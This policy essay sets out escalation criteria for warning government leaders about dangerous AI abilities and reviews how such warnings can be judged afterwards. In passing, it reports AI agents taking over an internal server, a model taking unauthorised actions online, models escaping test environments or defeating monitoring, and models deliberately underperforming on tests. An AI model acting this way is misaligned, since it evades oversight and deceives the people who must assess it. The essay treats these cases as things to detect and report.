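A complete criterion specifies what an official should look for, when to act, whom to tell and what should happen next. The example below is for hacking ability, and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What do officials watch? | The longest hacking job a model reliably completes, in hours of expert work |
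| Level | How much is enough? | 87 hours |
| Standard of evidence | How sure must they be? | The company's own result with full records; government testers repeat it afterwards |
| Recipient | Who must hear? | The National Security Adviser, with a copy to CISA |
| Deadline | How soon? | 24 hours after the company has the result |
| Pre-agreed response | What happens next? | CISA gets the model within a week |
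| Expiry date | When does the criterion lapse? | Six months after approval |

Existing rules have some of these parts. Biden's reporting order had an indicator and a level, but it named no one above the Commerce Department to receive an alarming result. The CRITIC directive has a recipient and a deadline, but its indicators are mostly events. Trump's June 2026 order has a level that few people may know, and it doesn't require officials to tell the president when a model passes it.

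When people write escalation criteria, they most often leave the response for later. Several AI companies have made "if-then commitments", which pair a dangerous ability (the "if") with a safety measure (the "then"). According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the idea was first proposed for countries. Its advantage is that nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive. Britain's national risk assessment, by contrast, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

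Agreed responses also give officials options between doing nothing and shutting AI down. Anthropic's two models were offline for 18 days in June, and Rasser (2026) argues for such options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts possible measures by severity, and by whether people lose control through an accident or because an AI system is deliberately undermining it. For accidents, the measures range from automatic kill switches and human checks at certain points to emergency shutdowns and splitting up national networks. Governments could prepare all of these now with fairly little political difficulty. Preparing for a system that deliberately undermines control would need national security authority.

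### Why the alert has to come early

If the alert goes out on the day a model becomes dangerous, the response will arrive late by however long it takes. Suppose an ability doubles every T months and the response takes L months. L months before the ability reaches the danger level D, it will have L/T doublings still to go, so it will stand at

A = D × 2^(−L/T).

A is the alert level. If the ability doubles every three months and the response takes six, there are two doublings to go, and the alert should go out at a quarter of the danger level. The table gives A as a share of D:

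| Response time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 87% | 93% |
| 3 months | 50% | 66% | 81% |
| 6 months | 25% | 44% | 66% |
| 12 months | 6% | 19% | 44% |

The formula gives the 87 hours in the example if danger begins at 200 hours, the response takes six months, and ability doubles every five months, the rate British testers had found for cyber tasks.

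A government that needs new people could realistically take six months to respond. The Institute for Law & AI found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that even the American government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. An agency that already had the staff and a signed access agreement could respond in weeks, so it could set a higher alert level and send fewer alerts about abilities that never become dangerous.

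The formula leaves out the time between tests. If testers measure models only every three months, a model can be up to three months past the alert level before anyone notices. Those three months should be added to the response time, making it nine months and lowering the alert level from 44 to 29 per cent of the danger level. Officials who assume a doubling time of five months when it is really three will also get too little notice, less than four months instead of six.

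The indicator also has to be something that can sensibly double, such as the length of a task. A percentage score on a test is unsuitable because a model that goes from 60 to 90 per cent has little room left to improve its score, and its abilities may have grown far more than the score has. Some abilities also arrive in jumps, and there is less notice when a model passes the alert level and the danger level together. For this reason the Federation of American Scientists wanted its system to work first as a "fire alarm" for sudden jumps, with continuous monitoring to follow if models became more dangerous.

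Officials may have extra time to act if a model is dangerous only in certain hands. Jack Clark of Anthropic expected downloadable Chinese models to trail Mythos Preview by at least a year. If officials feared only criminals with downloadable models, they could alert leaders when the best private model reached the dangerous level and, by his estimate, still have at least a year to prepare. But they could lose that time overnight if someone stole the private model's files.

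Early alerts should lead to milder measures than late ones. A result at 44 per cent of the danger level is a good reason to give CISA access but a poor reason to block a release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends the same separation for a possible government-run AI programme, with a "significant buffer" between the abilities that staff must report and those that would halt development. It also recommends reports at fixed intervals and after each large increase in computing power, so that leaders receive updates even if no test result reaches a threshold.

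### Five draft criteria

The draft below combines these ideas. Three of its subjects resemble the triggers in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). That paper calls for immediate escalation, even if no one has been hurt, when an AI system helps with weapons of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Each criterion in the draft would expire after six months.

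| Criterion | Indicator and level | Evidence | Recipient and deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | A model, released or not, reaches the alert level in hacking, biological weapons or automated AI research | Company result with records | National Security Adviser, 24 hours | Government testers and the agency that defends against the threat get access within a week |
| Assumption | A measured result contradicts a written assumption behind current policy | Two outside specialists find it plausible | President's regular reading, 7 days | The responsible department reviews the policy within 30 days |
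| Control | A model leaves its test environment or defeats its monitoring without permission | Records from the developer or a victim | National Security Adviser, 24 hours | The developer stops similar tests until it can explain the cause |
| Theft or release | Someone has copied, or is about to publish, the weights of a model above the danger level | Reasonable suspicion | President, at once | The developer locks down its systems; officials warn owners of critical systems |
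| Safeguard | A bypass gives users a dangerous ability that other available models lack | Government testers repeat it and try it on weaker models | National Security Adviser, 72 hours | The developer gets a deadline for a fix; withdrawal only if the fix fails |

The evidence required is lowest for the theft or release of a model because nobody can take the files back. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett notes that training a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few.

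Some of the responses need powers the American government doesn't have, such as the power to make a company stop its tests after a model escapes. Until Congress grants those powers, the control criterion would depend on agreements with the companies.

### Tips from interested parties

Officials often first hear of a problem from someone with a stake in it, such as a rival, an investor, a customer or an unhappy employee. Ignoring such people would be foolish, since the AI companies themselves are interested parties and most of the important warnings of 2026 came from them. A sensible rule for an unverified tip has four parts:

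1. The official who receives it passes it to government testers the same day, and may tell the National Security Adviser, but labels it unverified and states the source's interest.
2. Officials count sources by where the information came from, so several companies repeating one finding count once.
3. Testers try to reproduce the finding and repeat it on weaker models. The company concerned sees the evidence and can reply.
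4. Until the testers report, the government takes only steps that are cheap and easy to undo, unless there is evidence that someone is already doing harm.

Some invented numbers show why the steps should come in this order. Suppose only 2 per cent of alleged jailbreaks are dangerous, and a tip like this one is three times as likely when the jailbreak is dangerous. The tip raises the chance of danger to about 6 per cent. If testers reproduce the finding, which is ten times as likely for a dangerous jailbreak, the chance rises to 38 per cent. If weaker models then fail at the same task, which is five times as likely for a dangerous jailbreak, it rises to 75 per cent. If they succeed, it falls to a few per cent.

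If missing a real danger is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, a phone call is worth making once the chance that the danger is real passes 2.4 per cent, so the tip alone justifies one. A false alarm does far more harm if it leads officials to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If a needless withdrawal were as bad as leaving a dangerous product on sale, officials should wait to withdraw it until the chance passed 50 per cent. In this example, only the comparison with weaker models raises it that far.

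A tip deserves more weight when it goes against the source's interest, as when Amazon reported on a company it had invested in. But an honest source can still misjudge how much a finding matters.

### The draft against four cases

| Case | Criterion met | Alert under the draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | Assumption | Early January 2025 | The White House said it was looking into R1 on 28 January |
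| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability | Within a day of the company's result, before the release | Leaders heard at about the same time, but CISA waited weeks for the model |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Probably none | Phone call on 11 June, test results by 14 June | The order came on 12 June |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Control | 6 July at the latest, perhaps late May | Washington heard of OpenAI's role around 20 or 21 July |

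The draft would have helped most in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server, and it resumed hacking tests two days later. An alert by 6 July would have come five days before the break-in, and the agreed response would have kept the tests switched off. This depends on someone at OpenAI recognising that the criterion applied. On-call staff had treated such alerts as technical faults, but it is easier for them to judge whether a model left its test environment than whether an incident is serious.

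An escalation criterion would barely have sped up the warning about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic volunteered it. The criterion would have improved the response by giving CISA access to the model by mid-April at the latest, and by providing a written answer on who could use it before the dispute over that began.

The draft criteria would have allowed Andy Jassy's June call to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but probably prevented the order the next day. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report. If government testers had confirmed this, the safeguard criterion would not have applied. The reported suspicion that a group linked to China had access to Mythos falls under the criterion for theft or release. If officials had good evidence of copying, they should have told the president immediately, regardless of how serious the jailbreak was.

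DeepSeek is the case where the criteria are least certain to have worked. The assumption criterion works only if someone has written the assumption down, and the belief that China could not get far without the best chips seems to have been too widely shared for anyone to list it. Two outside specialists might also have taken more than a week to read DeepSeek's paper on V3. But even with a two-week delay, the news would have reached the president before the stock market fell.

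The four cases informed the criteria, so these results overstate how well the criteria would work. The cases are also all famous, so they are little help in estimating how often the criteria would raise needless alarms. The control criterion would have produced a tolerable number of further alerts in 2026, roughly half a dozen, counting the incidents at Anthropic, the German wiki and the British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The ability criterion might soon be far more annoying, since every leading model released after Mythos Preview would probably meet it.

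### Gaming, ageing and the unimagined

Companies could respond to fixed criteria by arranging not to meet them. Ortega concedes that his regime rewards a company for making as few claims as possible in its safety case, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable incidents. He suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that models can also learn to recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

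Companies may game an alert level by keeping a model's hacking ability just below it, which is not a problem because the public wanted that ability limited. Concealing the ability is a problem, and the best protection is to have criteria that draw on different evidence. The ability criterion relies on tests, but the control criterion relies on computer records and evidence from victims, which are harder for a company to manipulate. The risk of gaming justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the rest of a criterion.

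Officials can also game criteria. Edelstein and colleagues note that countries often weigh political and economic factors when deciding whether to report an outbreak. Similarly, a security adviser who expects an unwelcome response may decide that the evidence falls just short of the threshold. A short deadline leaves less time for this kind of reconsideration. Sending the alert to two recipients who don't report to each other can also reduce the risk.

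The objection that criteria age quickly is strongest for those based on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁵ a year later at the slowest rate, and less than 2 × 10²⁴ at the fastest. Criteria based on ability last longer, but defences also improve, so a threshold set before hospitals and banks have patched their software may be too low afterwards.

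Expiry dates keep criteria up to date only if someone does the review. If a review is missed, a government could be left with no criteria in the middle of a crisis or just after an election. An expired criterion should therefore stay in force until officials replace it, and they should escalate the overdue review to the National Security Adviser. Reviewers should give their reasons in writing. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising them, without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

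Governments cannot write indicators for dangers that nobody has imagined. The companies offer little help, since all 12 scored between zero and 10 per cent for having a way to discover new kinds of risk. The WHO's 1969 regulations had the same problem because they relied on a list of known diseases. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that the general questions introduced in 2005 can detect more emergencies than a fixed list.

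A sixth, general criterion for AI could copy the method with more concrete questions:

- Did the result surprise the government's own specialists?
- Could others copy it before the government could respond?
- Does it undermine a policy or plan now in force?
- Has anyone outside the developer already suffered harm, or come close to it?

Two yes answers would be enough to escalate a development. DeepSeek's V3 would have qualified even if nobody had written down the assumption that China couldn't build such a model, because anyone could download V3 and American policy rested partly on that assumption.

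The general criterion would raise many false alarms, probably at about the WHO's rate. Its alerts should therefore go to a weekly meeting of deputies from the main agencies, who can spend ten minutes on a strange result and decide whether to escalate it. The WHO can handle about 80 harmless outbreaks for every 44 real ones because it employs people to read the notices, while a president has thirty or forty other items to read that day.

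## How escalation decisions can be checked afterward

A government that adopted criteria like these would want to know after a year or two whether they worked. Officials could in principle count hits, misses and false alarms. But while they notice false alarms at once, they learn of a miss only when something goes badly wrong, and they keep no record of the hundreds of developments that somebody reviewed and did not escalate.

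### Why old decisions are hard to judge

Inquiries into intelligence usually follow failures. The Jeremiah review of India's nuclear tests and the commission on Iraqi weapons both began this way, and no president has ordered a similar review of a year in which nothing went wrong. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), an essay on Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war, argues that if Saddam Hussein had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been too certain and had trusted their sources too much. Investigators who study only failures can list the mistakes they find, but they can't tell whether successful estimates contained just as many.

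Knowing the outcome also changes how people read old files. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) warned that analysts overrate their own past judgements, that everyone else underrates them, and that these biases may be impossible to overcome. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* adds that critics overestimate how well they would have done in the analysts' place. The CIA has an interest in making its critics look unfair, but the problem is real. An investigator who opens the file on DeepSeek's V3 today knows which of many Chinese papers mattered, unlike an analyst in December 2024.

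A warning that prevents the event it forecasts can make the forecast look wrong. After American pressure stopped India's planned nuclear test in 1995, anyone scoring the forecast "India will test within months" would have marked it as a false alarm. Similarly, if Anthropic's partners repair their software in time and no bank suffers a disastrous break-in, sceptics will be able to say that the warning about Mythos Preview exaggerated the danger.

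### Ikani's three grades

One way round these problems is to grade the steps of a warning separately from the outcome. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to calling a whole warning a success or a failure, and instead gives it three grades on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure:

- **Analysis:** how accurately and how early analysts understood the threat.
- **Process:** whether the warning reached people who could act while there was still time.
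- **Political reception:** whether leaders took it seriously and considered a response, free of bias and political interest.

Reviewers can still rate leaders well on how they received a warning if the leaders weighed it and rejected it on its merits. Ikani counts the American warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success in Washington, even though it did not prevent the war.

She tested the scheme on three surprises, using 23 public records such as inquiry reports and leaked documents.

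| Case | Analysis | Process | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014, European Union | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

British officials had ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks since 2010, but they had prepared for influenza. In 2018 they rated the impact of a flu pandemic at five out of five and that of a newly identified infectious disease at three. When COVID-19 arrived, scientists and ministers had no agreed way of sharing information, and ministers delayed restrictions partly because they feared the economic damage.

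In the American case, the analysts had done their work. Dutch intelligence had got into the network of a Russian hacking group and told the NSA in 2015. The FBI agent who received the tip called the Democratic National Committee that September, and the switchboard transferred him to the general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016. In August, the CIA told the White House that Vladimir Putin had ordered the operation. By then, WikiLeaks had published 20,000 of the committee's emails.

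Before Russia seized Crimea, the EU's delegation in Moscow and its consulate on the peninsula both sent warnings, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeated them to their colleagues. Other governments dismissed the two ministers as "Russia hawks", and several of those governments had energy ties with Moscow to protect.

The election interference is the clearest failure of the three, because the White House heard about it too late. European ministers heard about Crimea in time but did not believe it. A lower escalation threshold would have helped little in either case, because the FBI needed direct contact with someone senior in the Democratic Party and the Europeans needed a reason to trust the Poles.

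The grades are one scholar's reading of public documents, and people grade such things inconsistently. In *Better Together*, 15 raters marked 64 analytical reports against the official US standards for intelligence analysis. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another even after training, but the averages of groups were reliable. *Better Together* recommends at least three raters for each report.

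The scheme also has no obvious place for a false alarm. Its lowest grade for analysis goes to cases where no warning came, and all three test cases were threats that materialised. The finding Amazon reported on Fable 5 in June 2026 was probably a false alarm, but the report would earn high marks for process and reception because it reached cabinet members within a day and they took it very seriously.

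### Keeping a log

To count both needless escalations and missed ones, an office has to log every item it considers, including those it does not escalate. For each item, an analyst would record a question with a deadline, a probability, the decision and the reason for it. Fixing these terms in advance prevents officials from defending a forecast as Admiral Hillenkoetter did in 1949, when he chose the more flattering of the two dates he had given for the Soviet bomb.

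Reviewers need to check the items that weren't escalated, because a list of alerts doesn't include the misses. With its low threshold, the hypothetical office that reviews 1,000 developments a year escalates about 54 and misses one important item among the other 946. A random check of 100 of those would find it only about one time in ten, so the office should follow up everything its analysts rated just below the threshold and add a small random sample of the rest.

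The log allows two standard measurements. Calibration compares the probabilities with what happened. If an analyst is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things she rates at 10 per cent will come true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Here is an invented example:

| Will this happen within six months? | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
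|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model like this in an attack | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A rival company matches the result | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Someone steals the model's files | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| A model this capable becomes free to download | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

The analyst's average squared error is 0.195. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. One surprise accounts for four-fifths of the analyst's total error, because squaring gives heavy weight to confident mistakes.

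### What scored forecasts have shown

The best evidence that an intelligence agency can check its forecasts afterward comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave most forecasts a probability out of ten in their internal drafts, but left these numbers out of the finished reports. The drafts contained 3,881 judgements, including 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had numbers. Two experts from outside the division established what had happened. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too vague for a yes or no, and after a few other exclusions 1,514 remained.

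Of these forecasts, 94 per cent gave a probability above 50 per cent to events that happened or below 50 per cent to events that didn't. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Assigning every forecast the overall frequency of events as its probability would have scored 0.240. Counting the forecasts without numbers as fifty-fifty guesses raised the average only to 0.097. The analysts' main fault was excessive caution, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy.

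In their published reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) doubted that the Canadians' questions were hard. About 96 per cent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and more than half earned an almost perfect score. Tetlock's earlier research, which had found experts to be poor forecasters, often asked about events five or more years away. Those experts were also anonymous, while the Canadians had to defend every line to a manager.

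A later Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and, like the first study, found them very well calibrated but too cautious. American results are more mixed. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that one study of 199 official judgements on nuclear proliferation found early overconfidence that lessened over time, and another of 99 forecasts found poor calibration overall. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations still do not track their accuracy.

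Friedman's own survey found that officials were overconfident in their quick judgements. He collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than 40 countries, mostly on questions of present fact. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not, but that was still worse than always answering 50 per cent.

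The officials also tended to overestimate the probability that a statement they read was true. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110 per cent. If an escalation form includes only the question "Is this a threat?", officials will therefore probably answer yes too often. The form should also include a question about the probability of the harmless explanation.

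The two groups' errors have opposite effects on an escalation rule. In the Canadian study, the correction that best fitted the data turned a stated 10 per cent into less than 1 per cent. In Friedman's survey, statements rated at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. If the escalation line is 2.4 per cent, the officials' "10 per cent" should therefore be treated as well above the line and the Canadians' as below it. An office can't know which kind of analyst it employs until it has compared their past estimates with what happened. The Canadian scale also went from zero to 10 per cent, so it had no number for a risk near the line.

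### Rare events and too few of them

An office could earn an excellent Brier score by ignoring every danger. If it gave all 1,000 developments a probability of zero, it would be wrong about the five important ones and score 0.0050. The office with the low threshold would score 0.0047 if it gave perfectly calibrated probabilities to its 54 alerts and to everything else. The scores are nearly the same, although the second office caught four dangers and the first caught none. Tetlock and Mellers make the same complaint about their own field, where an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect praise.

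Weighting the errors by harm shows the difference between the two offices. If a miss counts as much as 40 false alarms, the office that never escalates does 200 units of harm a year, and the office with the low threshold does 90.

But five real events a year are far too few to tell a good rule from a mediocre one. Suppose one system catches 80 per cent of important developments and another 60 per cent. An office that really catches 80 per cent will still catch three or fewer out of five in about a quarter of years, and so look no better than the weaker one. The number of real events needed under each system is roughly

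n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78.

The 1.96 limits the chance of mistaking luck for a difference to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists. At five events a year, it takes 16 years to collect about 80 events, so an office that changed its own rule would need 16 years of events before the change and 16 after it.

The office can measure its false-alarm rate much sooner than its miss rate. By the same formula, about 280 harmless developments under each system are enough to tell a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent from one of 1 per cent, and the office sees that many in under four months. Managers will therefore have reliable figures for false alarms and almost none for misses. If they rely on the figures they have, they will keep raising the threshold for escalation until a disaster makes them lower it. Tetlock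 and Mellers describe the second half of this cycle, in which agencies blamed for their last mistake simply move the threshold.

### Substitutes for waiting

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* notes that analysts can't watch the same civil war unfold thousands of times, because it happens only once. But they can practise on other material.

Replaying old cases is the cheapest method. Organisers assemble what people knew on a certain date, remove the names, and ask analysts who don't know the outcome whether they would have escalated the case. Edelstein and colleagues did something similar when they tested the WHO's outbreak rule on 175 past events. For technology, the set should mix real surprises with false alarms such as cold fusion. Most cases would have to be obscure, because anyone in the field would recognise Sputnik or DeepSeek. Replays measure how well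 analysts tell important cases from trivial ones, but are a poor guide to where they set the threshold for escalation in daily work. About a quarter of the events in the WHO test were real, and people who expect one real case in four are more alert than people who expect one in 200.

Planted test reports come closer to normal conditions. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* used a scenario written for the study, so the true importance of each report was known on a scale of one to five. An analyst who gave three or less to a report worth four or five had missed it. An office that receives five reports of that importance a year would need 16 years to collect 80 of them. If managers slipped 80 fake ones into its ordinary work each year, they could measure its hit rate in one year. But 94 per cent of the important-looking reports would then be fake, and a sensible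 analyst would begin to doubt all of them. Planting a handful a year would be safer but much slower. Someone senior would also have to stop each fake before it reached a minister.

Exercises test the whole chain of people involved in escalation, rather than an individual analyst. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend holding them in calm periods, when officials have time to find and fix weaknesses. They warn that people who play a foreign rival they don't know well end up acting as they themselves would. The larger risk is that nobody acts on the lessons. According to Ikani, a 2016 British pandemic exercise called Cygnus showed that information circulated poorly between government bodies, and investigators found the same fault after COVID-19.

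The last substitute is to have staff forecast many small questions that come due soon. Hundreds of these can resolve in a year, so staff accuracy can be judged much sooner than by counting rare disasters. By 2010 the US government's intelligence research agency, IARPA, had set up classified markets in which cleared employees bet on future events, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. *Too soon to tell* is a commentary on research that compared such a market with written intelligence reports. To score the reports, the researchers had readers turn the wording into probabilities. The commentary found that these readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The numbers they chose for the reports closely followed their own opinions, which is a good reason to have the original analyst write down a probability.

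Staff who forecast small questions well may not do as well on rare and important ones. Proctor found that warning requires paying more attention to what is possible than to what is likely, and staff trained to maximise their forecasting score could stop doing this. Forecasts are best used to check calibration, while replays and planted cases are best used to check for misses.

### Who can check a secret threshold

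Outsiders can't examine an intelligence agency's logs or the NSA's classified threshold. In Canada, however, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which is independent of the spy agencies, can read their files. NSIRA's *Review of the dissemination of intelligence* (2024) traced how reports of Chinese interference in Canadian politics moved through the government from 2018 to 2023. The reviewers had direct access to the systems of two intelligence agencies and looked at how information was "shared and escalated" to decision makers, according to NSIRA's *Tabling of the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency's special report*.

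Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) was able to judge a threshold as well as individual decisions. A panel of officials could alert the public to interference during an election, but only if the interference met a high threshold. According to CJME's *Spy watchdog's foreign meddling review finds unacceptable gaps in accountability* (2024), NSIRA found that traditional interference was unlikely ever to trigger an announcement, because it usually targets particular constituencies. Global News reports that the review also suggested a disagreement between the domestic intelligence service and the prime minister's national security adviser.

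Even this review came only after press leaks in 2022 had caused a public scandal. The government then responded as Tetlock and Mellers would predict. The national security adviser testified that, at the prime minister's direction, officials now brief upwards anything that mentions foreign interference and a member of Parliament, "regardless of its credibility" (openparliament.ca). That rule will prevent one kind of miss, but it will also send ministers many reports that deserve little of their time.

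The White House has not publicly named anyone to review the American threshold. The congressional intelligence committees or the agencies' inspectors general could do it, since both can already see classified material. The intelligence agencies also have an ombudsman for analytic standards, a post *Better Together* traces to the reforms after the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate. But the ombudsman works in the office of Jay Clayton, who also leads the president's AI task force, and would therefore be reviewing a superior's decisions. Each year, the reviewer could publish how many models the NSA examined, how many crossed the threshold, how long CISA waited for access, and how many models below the threshold later proved dangerous, without revealing any test questions.

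### Asking what leaders did

Most reviews cover events only until the warning reached a leader. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose that after a technological surprise, reviewers should also ask why leaders did not heed the warnings, why nobody had drawn up contingency plans, and what harm the inaction caused. They argue that the usual emphasis on failures of warning lets policymakers shift the blame for their own lack of preparation.

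In two of Ikani's three cases, political reception was rated a "significant failure". In the third, Obama's officials accepted the warning about Russia but, according to a Senate committee, debated their options without truly choosing one. Leaders can also weaken the analysis before it reaches them. Jervis wondered why British and American agencies did not revise their estimates in the last month before the Iraq war, when inspectors were finding nothing. His research on the American side suggested that intelligence officers had realised the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had stopped doing serious work on the question.

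Judging decisions in hindsight is as unfair to leaders as to analysts, though. A president who hears 50 warnings a year, four of them real, is right to do little about most of them, but people will remember the real one he neglected. For a fairer record, his staff could write a line or two when each warning arrives, noting what he decided and why. Reviewers could then compare how he handled the neglected warning with how he handled the other 49.

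Leaders have little reason to agree to written records of the warnings they receive, because such a record could be very damaging in an inquiry. Some would respond by asking for fewer warnings, or for warnings by telephone. Leaders often control the reviewers too. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians based its *Special Report on Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Processes and Institutions* (2024) almost entirely on classified documents and delivered it to the prime minister in March. Parliament received a revised version in June.
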